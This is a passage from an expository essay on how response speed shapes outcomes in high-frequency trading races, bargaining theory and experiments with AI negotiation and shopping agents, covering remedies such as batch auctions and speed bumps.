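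A simplified version of their model shows who pays for this. Suppose $N$ equally fast firms follow a share. One acts as market maker, quoting prices a distance $h$ above and below the share's value, and the rest wait to snipe. Between one piece of news and the next, $a$ ordinary investors trade with the market maker, each paying it $h$ per share. Each piece of news moves the value by $J$, up or down. The market maker's cancellation arrives first one time in $N$, so for each piece of news it earns

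$$ah - \frac{N-1}{N}(J-h)$$

per share, while each sniper earns an average of $(J-h)/N$. Firms are free to swap roles, so the two must be equal, which gives

$$h = \frac{J}{a+1}.$$

If news moves the value by 5 pence once a minute and four investors trade in between, $h$ is 1 penny, as in the race above. If each investor trades 1,000 shares, together they pay £40 a minute, which is also what a successful snipe earns. With four firms, the market maker and the three snipers each average £10 a minute, all of it from the investors. If nobody could snipe, competition between market makers in this model would push the spread to zero.

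Suppose the four firms can now buy faster equipment for £5 a minute each. If none of them buys it, each keeps its £10. A firm that buys it alone wins every race and makes £35 after costs, while the others make nothing. If all four buy it, they are equally fast again and each makes £5. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where buying is defecting. The £5 profit also attracts new firms. Once eight firms have bought the equipment, their spending equals everything the investors pay, and no profit is left.

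Faster equipment does not reduce the £40, because that sum depends on how often news arrives and how far it moves the price. If every firm's reaction lag halves, one firm still arrives first. A firm that kept last year's equipment would lose every race, so firms have to keep upgrading just to stay level.

### Measuring the races

Ordinary market data record trades and successful cancellations but not failed attempts, so they show the winner of a race but not the losers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's own message records, which the British financial regulator had legally required the exchange to hand over. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, including every notice that an attempt had come too late. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's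 network timestamped all the messages.

To count as a race, at least two participants had to act on the same share at the same price and at the same time. They could all be trying to trade, or some could be trying to trade and others to cancel. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. "The same time" is harder to define than the other conditions, because no two messages arrive at the same moment if the clock is precise enough.

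Aquilina and colleagues treated two messages as simultaneous if the second came too soon to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed at least another 29 to respond. A second message that arrived 100 microseconds after the first must therefore have been a response to the same news. (They never allowed more than 500 microseconds, however slow the exchange was.)

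By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the median was 46. These figures measure the winner's lead, not how long it took to react. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won, because the lead was small enough for random delays inside the exchange's computers to reverse the order.

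Races took up about 0.04 seconds of the trading day for the average FTSE 100 share but made up about 22% of the value traded. Six firms had over 80% of the wins and over 80% of the losses, so the same firms kept racing each other and none could be sure of winning a particular race. Snipers, who try to trade on outdated quotes before they are cancelled, won about 90% of races, and firms trying to cancel their quotes won about 10%. The top six firms did most of the sniping, but they had also posted 42% of the quotes that were sniped, so they were often sniping each other.

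The average race was worth about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner's trade was at a loss one second later. Averaged over all trading outside races, the winnings came to about 0.5 basis points, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors actually paid a spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper.

They estimate the total for the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year. This estimate is much less certain than the London figures, because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It also leaves out currencies, bonds and futures, where traders race too.

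The method misses any snipe that nobody else attempted, and it is hard to use elsewhere because exchanges rarely release failed messages. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found trades a few microseconds apart in data from CME, a large American futures exchange. Races are the leading explanation for these trades, but the public data cannot confirm it.

### What the fastest firm earns

If only the order of arrival matters, a firm's income should depend on its rank and not on its lag in microseconds. Baron and colleagues tested this with five years of Swedish trading records that identified 16 high-frequency firms. They measured how long a firm took to place an order of its own after another trader accepted one of its quotes in the same share. The fastest 0.1% of these responses gave the firm's lag for the month.

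A 2017 working paper found that firms outside the five fastest earned about 11,000 Swedish kronor a day on average. A place in the top five added about 15,000, and first place added another 25,000, so the fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as firms outside the top five. After accounting for rank, the paper found no clear effect of the lag itself. The fastest firms earned more because they reached more opportunities first, not because they earned more per krona traded.

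A well-run firm might have both faster computers and better strategies. To separate the effect of speed from that of skill, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered traders a faster connection. Firms that moved up the speed ranking improved their performance more than firms that moved down, but only seven firms changed rank, so the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

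Their data also fit the prediction that the profits last. Between 2010 and 2014 the fastest firm's lag fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10. New firms entered, yet trading revenue remained as concentrated in a few firms as before.

### When rain slows the fastest traders

Weather between Chicago and New York provides a cleaner test of what differences in speed cost other traders. Futures trade mainly in Chicago and shares mainly near New York, so traders race to carry price changes from one to the other. In 2010 a company laid a straighter fibre-optic cable between the two. By the end of that year a microwave network was faster still, because signals travel faster through air than through glass. In 2011 and 2012 only a small group of firms could use microwave links, and heavy rain or snow interrupted those links.

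*Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) compared trading in wet and dry weather. When it rained or snowed, New York prices responded to Chicago prices two milliseconds later than in dry weather, exactly the difference in transmission time between microwave and cable. Market makers' losses to better-informed traders fell by up to 6.7%, and trading costs by up to 5.2%.

The results held when Shkilko and Sokolov used only rain in Ohio, which all the microwave routes cross and where few financial firms are based, so the weather's effects on traders' moods are unlikely to explain them. They also found that trading costs fell again after a lasting change in the winter of 2012–13, when one network operator began selling the latest prices from its microwave link to anyone who subscribed.

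The simple model doesn't predict these savings, because its spread is the same whether one firm is fast or all of them are. The savings may arise because real market makers compete harder when no firm has a speed advantage. In Shkilko and Sokolov's 2016 draft, trading costs fell by more than market makers' losses did, which suggests this explanation.

### The case for fast traders

Speed also protects firms that post quotes. A market maker that can cancel in time loses less to snipers, so it can offer a narrower spread. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, review the research and find that high-frequency traders typically narrow spreads when they post quotes, but can raise other people's costs when they snipe. In Sweden, for example, market makers were the main buyers of faster connections, and trading became cheaper as a result. Baron and colleagues also found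 that the fastest firms earned more on both the quotes they posted and the quotes they took.

Harts, who headed a lobby group for high-frequency traders, argued that the rain study supports the industry because costs fell once fast links became widely available. His reading of the 2012–13 change is fair, but it does not follow that races cost nothing once access is wide. Six firms still dominated the London races in 2015.

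Much of the disagreement comes from comparing studies that measure different things. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that computers have made trading much cheaper than it was on trading floors. Their figures measure only what snipers take, not what would happen to spreads if high-frequency traders left. The rain study, which mostly covers funds that track an index, measures the effect of a two-millisecond gap between traders who are all extremely fast. The Swedish study of connections measures what happens when the main buyers of speed are market makers. These findings can all be true, and none provides much evidence about rare breakdowns such as the 2010 flash crash.

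### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose to end the races by having exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then hold an auction, instead of handling each message as it arrives. All trades in an auction would happen at one price, at which the number of shares buyers want matches the number on offer.

Suppose the share's value jumps to £10.05 in the middle of an interval. A sniper's order arrives 50 microseconds later, and the market maker's cancellation arrives after one millisecond. On today's exchanges, the sniper buys at £10.01 before the cancellation arrives. In the batch auction, both messages arrive long before the interval ends, so the exchange removes the £10.01 offer before the auction takes place.

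The slow market maker is still exposed if the news arrives in the last millisecond, which happens about 1% of the time. Even then, a sniper cannot win just by being early. If several firms want the 1,000 shares, they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up to about £10.05, so the market maker sells at roughly the right price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as turning competition on speed into competition on price.

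Several European exchanges already run periodic auctions, but they also offer continuous trading, where the races can carry on. These auctions therefore do not show what would happen if an exchange switched completely, and the 17% saving has been calculated but not observed. One obstacle to switching is that exchanges make money by selling speed, for example by renting space for traders' computers beside their own, as *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) notes.

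The right length for an interval is also uncertain. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* models auctions held every second on Ethereum, a blockchain that normally processes transactions in 12-second slots. It cites earlier work by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange lets market makers correct old quotes sooner but also makes them less likely to meet an ordinary investor before the next sniper arrives. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies an alternative, also on blockchains, in which traders bid money for the right to go first. The money then goes to the platform instead of to equipment makers.

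### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds before it processes an order. Delaying every message by the same amount doesn't change who wins a race, because the messages stay in the same order. An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would trade immediately but lets cancellations through without delay. VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps* explains that the exchange may therefore process a cancellation before an order that arrived slightly earlier.

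With a delay of three milliseconds, the sniper's order from the example above arrives after 50 microseconds but is held until 3.05 milliseconds. The market maker's cancellation arrives after one millisecond and takes effect at once, so the market maker avoids the trade even though its reaction lag was 20 times as long. Snipers still have some reason to be fast, because if the cancellation had come too late, whichever sniper's order arrived first would again have got the shares.

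Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, and Aramian and Comerton-Forde bring together results from exchanges that have tried delays and from one that banned sniping by professional traders.

| Exchange | Rule | Effect on spreads |
|---|---|---|
| **IEX (United States)** | 350-microsecond delay, except when the exchange itself updates orders tied to the market price | Down about 3% |
| **TSX Alpha (Canada)** | Random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds, which traders posting large enough orders could pay to avoid | Up in one study, slightly down across the market in another |
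| **Eurex (Germany)** | 3-millisecond delay on orders for French share options that would trade immediately | Down 8.5% where a rival exchange listed the same options |
| **Aquis (Europe)** | Firms trading with their own money may not take other traders' quotes | Down 11% |

The Eurex result is the most useful because the delay was asymmetric and the same options also traded on Euronext in Paris, which had no delay. Brolley and Cimon had predicted in *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity, and Price Discovery* that fast traders would move to the exchange without a delay and make trading there more expensive. Le Moign found signs that they did move, but spreads on Euronext also fell, by 7.2%. Competition between the exchanges might explain this, but it is hard to rule out that something else made French options cheaper to trade that year. In options listed only on Eurex, fast traders became less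 active but spreads did not clearly change.

Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that speed bumps help the exchanges that adopt them, but that their effect on whole markets is unknown. IEX handles only about 2% of American trading, and TSX Alpha changed its fees when it added its delay. Regulators have been wary of speed bumps. According to the consultancy Greenwich, the US Securities and Exchange Commission did not approve an asymmetric speed bump that the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed in 2017.

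In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), Khapko and Zoican used a laboratory market to test whether delays discourage spending on speed. Participants spent 20% less on speed when cancellations could skip the delay, but as much as before when the delay applied to everyone. This fits the theory, but even the 20% cut left most of the spending in place.

### What carries over to AI agents

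AI agents will face the same kind of race whenever several of them try to buy the same item at an outdated price. If an online shop lists its last £30 kettle at £3, an agent that takes 40 seconds to order it will lose it to one that takes 39. Slightly faster hardware would get the slower agent's owner the whole £27 discount, but the advantage would disappear once the other owner bought the same hardware.

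The remedies also apply to shopping agents, but with much longer intervals. In the batch auction above, the market maker's one-millisecond lag left it exposed for 1% of each 100-millisecond interval. If one shopping agent is a second slower than another, the interval would have to last 100 seconds to limit the faster agent's advantage to 1% of cases. That delay would be acceptable when buying a kettle but too long when booking a taxi.

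Threats, which drive the results in repeated games and pricing, matter little in these races. A sniper does not try to influence the market maker's next move, and would take the £40 even if the two firms never met again. The market maker protects itself by widening its spread, which costs its ordinary customers as much as it costs the sniper. The evidence from trading therefore strongly supports the claim that arriving first is valuable, but we cannot learn from it whether a fast agent can coerce a slow one.

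When a market maker cannot change its prices quickly, its rivals buy everything it has offered at the old price. Slowness had the opposite effect in the petrol market, where Coles's rivals raised their own prices once it could no longer respond quickly.

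## How response time affects the division of a bargain

In the standard theory of bargaining, the side that can make a counteroffer sooner gets the larger share, because it loses less time by refusing an offer. Small changes in the theory's assumptions can remove or reverse this advantage.

### Taking turns

Suppose a supplier's agent, A, and a buyer's agent, B, negotiate the price of a machine. The supplier will accept anything above £9,000 and the buyer will pay up to £10,000. A deal therefore creates a surplus of £1,000, and the price determines how they divide it. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the two sides take turns making offers until one accepts. Each can accept immediately, but A needs $a$ seconds to make a counteroffer and B needs $b$ seconds. Both discount later gains at a rate $r$.

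Let $x$ be the share A asks for when it makes an offer, and $y$ the share B asks for when it does. B can accept $1-x$ now, or refuse and get $y$ after $b$ seconds. A does best by offering just enough to make B accept, and B treats A the same way, so

$$1-x = e^{-rb}\,y, \qquad 1-y = e^{-ra}\,x.$$

Solving for A's share gives

$$x = \frac{1-e^{-rb}}{1-e^{-r(a+b)}},$$

which tends to $b/(a+b)$ as both times shrink. If A needs 2 seconds and B needs 8, A gets 80% of the surplus, or £800. It matters little who starts. At a rate of 0.01 per second, A gets 81% if it makes the first offer and 79% if B does.

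*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives the same formula with a discount factor for each side's turn in place of the response times. It also sets out the proof that, under fairly general conditions, this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on threats it would not carry out. The two sides agree on the first offer, so nobody spends the 2 or the 8 seconds. The response times matter only because both sides know what they would lose by refusing.

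A slow agent is therefore in the same position as an impatient one. If the two sides discount at different rates, $r_A$ and $r_B$, A's share tends to

$$\frac{r_B\,b}{r_A\,a + r_B\,b},$$

so B can make up for being four times slower by being four times as patient.

### If accepting takes time too

The formula assumes that B can accept at once and is slow only when it makes a counteroffer. This fits an agent that can instantly check a price against a limit but needs longer to draft new terms. The assumption does not hold for an agent that has to reason at length before it knows whether to accept, because accepting takes it as long as making a counteroffer.

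In that case the advantage reverses. B's reply takes 8 seconds to send whether it accepts or refuses, so refusing adds only the 2 seconds B waits for A's answer, whereas A has to wait 8 seconds for B if it refuses. The same derivation gives A a share of $a/(a+b)$, which is 20%.

More generally, suppose A needs $a'$ seconds to accept an offer and B needs $b'$. For short times, A's share is about

$$\frac{b - b' + a'}{a+b}.$$

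If A takes 2 seconds to respond and B takes 8, A gets 80% when both can accept instantly, 50% when accepting takes half as long as countering, and 20% when it takes just as long. Whether a faster model gets its owner better terms therefore depends on which part of the negotiation it speeds up.

The turn-taking is also an assumption, since a real agent could improve its offer without waiting for an answer. In *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers*, Perry and Reny let each side make offers whenever it likes, provided it waits a fixed time between its own offers. If both can react almost instantly, the outcomes resemble Rubinstein's. If reacting takes time, the two sides may take a while to agree, and the possible delay grows without limit as reaction times increase.

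### When seconds cost almost nothing

The limiting share of 80% does not depend on $r$, so it stays the same even when waiting is almost free. At an interest rate of 10% a year, delaying a £1,000 gain by 8 seconds costs about 0.0025 pence. According to the formula, B accepts £200 instead of £500 to avoid that loss.

This result no longer holds if money has a smallest unit. Suppose both sides expect an even split, and A asks for a penny more. B can refuse and get its £500 eight seconds later. The delay costs B about a thousandth of a penny, so B does better by refusing, and A gains nothing by asking. The same reasoning supports any other split that both sides expect. Binmore and colleagues give the example of players dividing a dollar into whole cents. If each player values the next round at more than 99% of the present one, every possible division is an equilibrium.

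They judge that this is seldom a problem, because the smallest unit of money is usually worth less than the differences in time that people care about. This reasoning is less convincing for software that replies in seconds, because at 10% a year, an 8-second wait costs a penny only if the gain at stake is about £400,000.

A small running cost can have an even larger effect. Suppose each side pays a fixed amount for every second of negotiation, perhaps for computing, and does not otherwise mind waiting. If both sides reply equally fast, Binmore and colleagues report that the one with the lower cost gets the whole surplus when it makes the first offer, and nearly all of it when it does not. If their speeds differ, the outcome depends on each side's cost per second multiplied by the time it needs to make a counteroffer. With equal costs per second, A takes the entire £1,000, and would do so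 even if A took 7.9 seconds to respond and B took 8. But if A's faster hardware costs more than four times as much per second as B's, B takes nearly everything.

Adding ordinary interest of 10% a year barely changes this result. A difference of three thousandths of a penny in the cost of a counteroffer still gives one side the whole of a £1,000 surplus. A theory this sensitive to tiny differences in cost is a poor guide to what will happen. When waiting costs so little, what each side expects the other to accept, such as an even split, probably matters more than speed.

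With a third party, the model also no longer predicts a particular division. If all three must agree and each values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now, any division can be an equilibrium.

### When waiting is expensive

The formula is more credible when time destroys something that both sides want. Suppose a grower's agent is selling a lorryload of strawberries in a sale worth £10,000 to the two sides together, and the fruit loses 2% of that value every hour. An 8-second wait costs 44 pence and an 8-minute wait costs £27. Both sums are small beside £10,000, but too large to disappear when prices are rounded to the nearest penny.

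Suppose there is a constant risk that some outside event ends the talks and leaves both sides with nothing. This has the same effect as discounting, as it did in the repeated games, so A still gets about 80%. But if the risk comes from refusing an offer rather than from waiting, for instance because each refusal might offend the other side's owner, then a refusal carries the same risk for both sides however quickly they reply, and they split the surplus equally.

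The division can also change when one side could make a deal elsewhere. Suppose the formula would leave B with £200, but B can buy a similar machine elsewhere and gain £300. A then has to leave B £300 and keeps £700. If the other machine would gain B only £150, the division stays the same, because B does better by continuing to bargain. A good alternative therefore limits how much a slow agent can lose to a faster one.

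This assumes that a side can leave only after it has heard and refused an offer. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant, designed for deals made quickly over the telephone, in which a side can also leave when the other refuses its offer. It can then say that its offer is final and hang up if the other side refuses. The other side believes this threat in some equilibria but not in others. An agent that can end a session at any moment is closer to the telephone case.

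So far each side has known what the deal is worth to the other, but when one side does not know this, the other's delay can convey information. A seller who would gain little from a sale loses less by putting it off than one who would gain a lot, so a long silence may persuade the buyer that the seller really needs a high price. In the model in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987), bargainers choose how long to wait before replying and use the delay to signal their strength. The delay remains even when the shortest possible time between offers becomes very small. A fast agent may therefore have a reason to reply slowly, but an agent that is unavoidably slow sends no such signal if the other side knows why it is late.

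### Deadlines

A fast agent can also set a deadline that a slow one cannot meet. If A's offer expires after five seconds and B needs eight to make a counteroffer, B is in the same position as the buyer whose supplier went offline, provided A really would leave. If A would still negotiate after the deadline, B can ignore it.

Suppose instead that the talks must end at noon, and that neither side loses anything by waiting until then. Whoever makes the last offer can ask for nearly everything. B cannot counter anything A proposes in the last eight seconds, but A can answer B until two seconds before noon. B can get around this by preparing its final offer in advance and sending it with one second left. If A does the same, the two offers cross, like the letters in Schelling's example, and both sides may end up with nothing if their demands are incompatible.

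People often settle at the last moment. In 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker reported laboratory experiments in which many agreements came in the final seconds before the time limit. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because players who can work out how the talks will end have no reason to delay agreeing. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) suggests that some bargainers lose track of time. Its example is an organisation whose members share a goal but struggle to keep each other informed, so the organisation as a whole forgets what it has already done. Software has a clock, but an agent built on a language model may not use it well. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) finds that such models adapt unreliably when they negotiate under real-time deadlines.

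Online auctions show that the effect of response time depends on how bidding ends. An eBay auction closes at a fixed time, so a bidder who needs 30 seconds to respond can't answer a bid made with five seconds left. Amazon used to run auctions that were extended whenever a late bid came in, until ten minutes had passed without another. Roth and Ockenfels compared the two sites in 2002 and found far more last-minute bidding on eBay. Under Amazon's rule, a bidder who could respond within ten minutes had no disadvantage against even the fastest program.

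Slow bidders on eBay can also protect themselves by entering their true maximum at the start. The site then raises their bid automatically when somebody else bids, so a last-second bid beats them only if it is higher than that maximum. Bidding late works best against people who raise their bids a little at a time.

Both remedies could work in negotiations between agents. A platform could keep every offer open for at least a minute and extend the talks after each new offer. An agent that takes 8 seconds to respond would then always have time to answer an agent that takes 2. The slow agent's owner could also let a simple program accept any offer above a fixed limit, so that such offers wouldn't expire before the agent's language model had finished reasoning.

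### Replying quickly and settling early

An agent that replies in two seconds can reply four times in the time a slower agent needs to reply once, so it does not have to settle in the first round. It loses this advantage if it has first-proposal bias, which means it accepts the first offer it receives without comparing later ones.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to models that settle readily. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, 13 language models each played 1,800 negotiations over a single price. The other side was always a program with a hidden limit, which the model had to infer from the program's offers and messages. In two thirds of the negotiations, a deal that suited both sides was possible.

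Almost every model closed nearly all of these deals, but the terms varied widely. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which tended to compromise quickly, reached agreement 99.9% of the time and kept 52% of the surplus when it did. Claude Opus 4.6 reached agreement 99.3% of the time and kept 70%. Ranking the models only by completed deals would therefore have put Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro first.

The benchmark favours patience, however. The models lost nothing by waiting in these negotiations, and the simulated program became more likely to accept as the rounds ran out. Even so, stubbornness alone did not produce better results. Zhang and colleagues also ran three simple programs that moved a fixed fraction of the way towards their own limit with each offer. The one that moved 30% of the way kept 39% of the surplus on its deals, while the one that moved only 1% kept 30% and closed fewer deals. Claude did better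 than either, so holding out does not fully explain its advantage.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in which delay reduced the value of a deal. A buyer and a seller bargained over the size of an order and its price, and the buyer knew more about demand. The prompts told both agents how much value each side lost with every round. In theory, such a pair should agree after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, before counting delay, captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. They then lost between 21% and 34% of it to delay, depending on how patient the prompts said they were.

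They would not necessarily have done better by settling sooner. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75), but captured 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which the strongest never did. If each round reduces the surplus by as much as Liang and Xu's overall figures imply, the extra half-round would use up roughly 5 to 9 percentage points of it, about as much as the strongest models gained by bargaining better.

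When two programs exchange offers in seconds, the real loss from another round may be close to zero. Liang and Xu use discounting to test how agents cope when continuing reduces their payoff, not to estimate what time is worth. If the real loss is that small, the strongest models' longer negotiations would almost certainly be worthwhile.

Liang and Xu's results also suggest how a slow agent might get better terms without becoming faster. Among the factors that the experiments changed, the patience stated in the prompts explained 90% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus. An owner can set this stated patience freely, whatever the owner actually loses by waiting. In Rubinstein's model, an agent that needs 8 seconds to respond could match one that needs 2 if its owner told it to discount the future at a quarter of the other agent's rate. More patience was not always better in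 the experiments, because the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. Each agent also knew the other's stated patience from the prompts. Outside the experiments, an agent normally cannot read the other side's instructions, so a slow agent would have to show its patience by turning offers down.

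## Experiments with AI agents of different speeds

If a buyer's agent accepts the first offer it receives, the fastest seller gets the sale, even if a slower one would have charged less. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found in *Magentic Marketplace* that language models shopping in a simulated market behave much like this.

### Buyers that take the first proposal

In this market, language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves crispy flautas and has outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, writes to restaurants that look suitable, and pays for one of the proposals they send back. The customer pays the price either way, but receives a fixed value only if the purchase meets every requirement. A second version replaces the restaurants with building contractors.

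Between 60% and 100% of the time, the models chose the first proposal to arrive, and they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web summary of the study, gives the shares for individual models.

| Buyer's model | Took the first proposal | Took the second | Took the third |
|---|---|---|---|
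| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

All these figures are multiples of one fifteenth, so each model probably made about 15 purchases. Together, the five models would then have taken the first proposal about 69 times out of 75, compared with 25 if they had chosen at random, so the preference is real. Its size is much less certain, because the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is based on 14 purchases against one, and the ratio for GPT-4.1 was only 4.5 when it was hiring contractors.

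The experiment also provides little evidence about the effects of speed itself. Bansal and colleagues do not describe making some sellers faster than others. They recorded the order in which proposals arrived, which may partly reflect the order in which the buyer's agent wrote to the sellers.

### What the habit costs

These buyers gave up quality only if the later proposals were better. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses in a companion test of whether models prefer businesses near the top of the search results, but they do not say whether they did the same in the test of arrival order. If the proposals were identical there too, a buyer lost nothing by taking the first, and the result shows only a preference for the earliest proposal. Bansal and colleagues argue that better offers would lose if they came late, but they did not test this.

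Accepting the first quote would still be expensive in a market where prices differ, because the buyer cannot know whether a later quote would be lower. Suppose three sellers each quote a price between £20 and £30, with every price equally likely. The first quote averages £25 and the lowest of the three averages £22.50, so a buyer that never compares pays about 11% more on average. Sellers would also adapt. A seller that expects to reply first can quote £30, and the others gain more by replying faster than by cutting their prices.

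Other results from the same market suggest that the models do compare restaurants when the restaurants differ. In the main experiments, restaurants differed in price and amenities. According to Microsoft, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 nearly reached the best possible outcome when the directory returned only the three best matches. They did better than a customer who knew which restaurants met every requirement but picked one at random. An agent that bought from whichever suitable restaurant answered first should have done no better than that customer. The models were therefore probably comparing prices, perhaps by asking about them before any restaurant sent a formal proposal.

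The bias may do more harm when there are more sellers. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell from about 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4, but only from about 1,850 to 1,700 with GPT-4.1. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents wrote to more unsuitable businesses, received poor proposals early and accepted them. The bias may explain only part of the fall, because Claude Sonnet 4 also often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted, and it may have struggled with the amount of text.

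### Newer models and possible remedies

Nobody seems to have repeated the test of arrival order with 2026 models. In the closest study, *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to make 3,600 choices between hotels shown side by side, then reversed the order and asked again. For 23 of the models, the order did not decide the choice, and most of them weighed price and quality. The other five, all small models with at most eight billion parameters, picked whichever hotel came first 88% to 100% of the time.

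This shows that capable models can compare offers they already have, but not that newer models wait for more offers, because position on a page is different from arrival time. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much more an AI shopper will pay because of a marketing cue, found a strong bias towards options that came first.

An early offer can also influence a negotiation without being accepted. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a buyer and a seller haggled over a camera. The final price was generally highest when the seller opened at $550, lower when the seller opened at $520, and lowest when the buyer made the first offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found the same effect in a market with several traders, where the side that moved second made opening offers close to the first side's offer. A faster agent could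 benefit by making the first offer, although both studies varied who went first, not how quickly the agents replied.

A platform could counter first-proposal bias by holding all proposals for 30 seconds and then releasing them together in random order, as a batch auction does with orders for shares. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, but Kireyev's results suggest that it would work for capable models.

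Training might also help. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a model sells an item to one of three buyers with different secret budgets. In one example, the untrained model pursued the buyer who opened at $10.50, slightly above the others, and missed another buyer who could pay far more. It captured 1.5% of the available surplus. After training, the model quoted $34.99 to all three, identified the buyer who raised its bid most, and pushed that buyer up to $32.50, capturing 84.7%. The untrained model followed the highest opening bid rather than the earliest, but sounding out every buyer before settling would correct both mistakes.

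### Thinking longer or acting sooner

So far, an agent's speed has not affected how well it decides. With a language model, speed and decision quality are hard to separate because the usual ways to get faster replies are to limit its reasoning or use a smaller model.

A simple model shows how long an agent should think. Suppose that a decision reached after $t$ seconds of thought is worth $1-e^{-kt}$, so that more thought helps but by less and less. Suppose also that the opportunity may vanish at any moment, at a rate $\lambda$, so the chance that it is still there is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The agent then does best by maximising

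$$(1-e^{-kt})\,e^{-\lambda t},$$

which gives

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1+\frac{k}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $k$ at 0.1 per second, the agent should think for about 24 seconds if opportunities last 100 seconds on average, about 7 seconds if they last 10, and just under 1 second if they last 1. Faster hardware raises $k$. If $k$ doubles when opportunities last 10 seconds, the best thinking time falls from 6.9 seconds to 5.5, but the agent does about 59% more reasoning than before, so its reply is both sooner and better.

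In some tasks, a hasty decision is worse than none. If a decision made without any thought loses as much as a perfect one gains, the value of a decision made after $t$ seconds of thought becomes $1-2e^{-kt}$. The agent then needs 6.9 seconds to break even, so if opportunities last only one second, it should usually not act.

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested language models in the fighting game Street Fighter and in a trading simulation based on historical prices. In Street Fighter, a delayed move often means getting hit, and the tactics are fairly simple. Agents that responded 20% faster consistently beat slower ones, and small models played well if they had good prompts. In the trading simulation, the model that answered first got the best price, and the advantage shrank steadily with delay. Small models answered sooner but often misread the market, and their bad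 trades cancelled out the benefit of speed.

Kang and colleagues made models faster by storing some of their numbers with 4 bits of precision instead of 8. As the models got faster, their results in Street Fighter and trading improved at first, then worsened as they began to make poorer decisions. Choosing the right mix of 4-bit and 8-bit precision for each task raised the win rate in Street Fighter by up to 80% and the daily trading return by up to 26.5%.

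### Reasoning models in real time

*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without time pressure. Two models command identical armies on a map of hexagons, each seeing only what its own units can see. The turn-based version has no limit on thinking time, but in the real-time version the battle continues while a model thinks. Li and colleagues rated the models with a version of the Elo system used in chess.

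| Model | Turn-based rating | Real-time rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned** | 877 | 1157 |
| **Qwen3-30B, reasoning** | 1006 | 972 |
| **Kimi-K2, instruction-tuned** | 835 | 915 |
| **Kimi-K2, reasoning** | 1206 | 843 |
| **GLM-4.6** | 1099 | 1181 |

The two Qwen3-30B models have the same size and architecture, but one writes out long reasoning before it acts. With unlimited time the reasoning model was stronger by 128 points, and in real time it was weaker by 184. Kimi-K2's reasoning version won every match in the turn-based game and came second from last in real time. (Ratings are comparable only within a column, because the two versions had different sets of players.)

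The faster Qwen model won by acting more often, not by acting better. It took 492 actions per game, compared with 95 for the reasoning model. Nearly a third of its commands failed, compared with about a fifth of the reasoning model's. Even if these action totals include all the failed commands, the faster model carried out more than four times as many valid actions.

The gap of 184 points somewhat overstates the fast model's lead, because this rating gives extra credit for winning quickly and losing few units. On the standard Elo scale the gap was 124 points, or about two wins in every three games. A model can also combine good decisions with quick replies, as GLM-4.6 did. It was one of the better models in the turn-based game and the best in real time. Li and colleagues attribute its real-time result partly to the highly optimised servers it ran on.

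These experiments are among the few in which language models of different speeds compete directly. But the games are zero-sum, like matching pennies, so a fast agent could do badly only by making bad decisions. The experiments did not test whether a slower rival could beat a fast agent by committing first, as a player can in Chicken.

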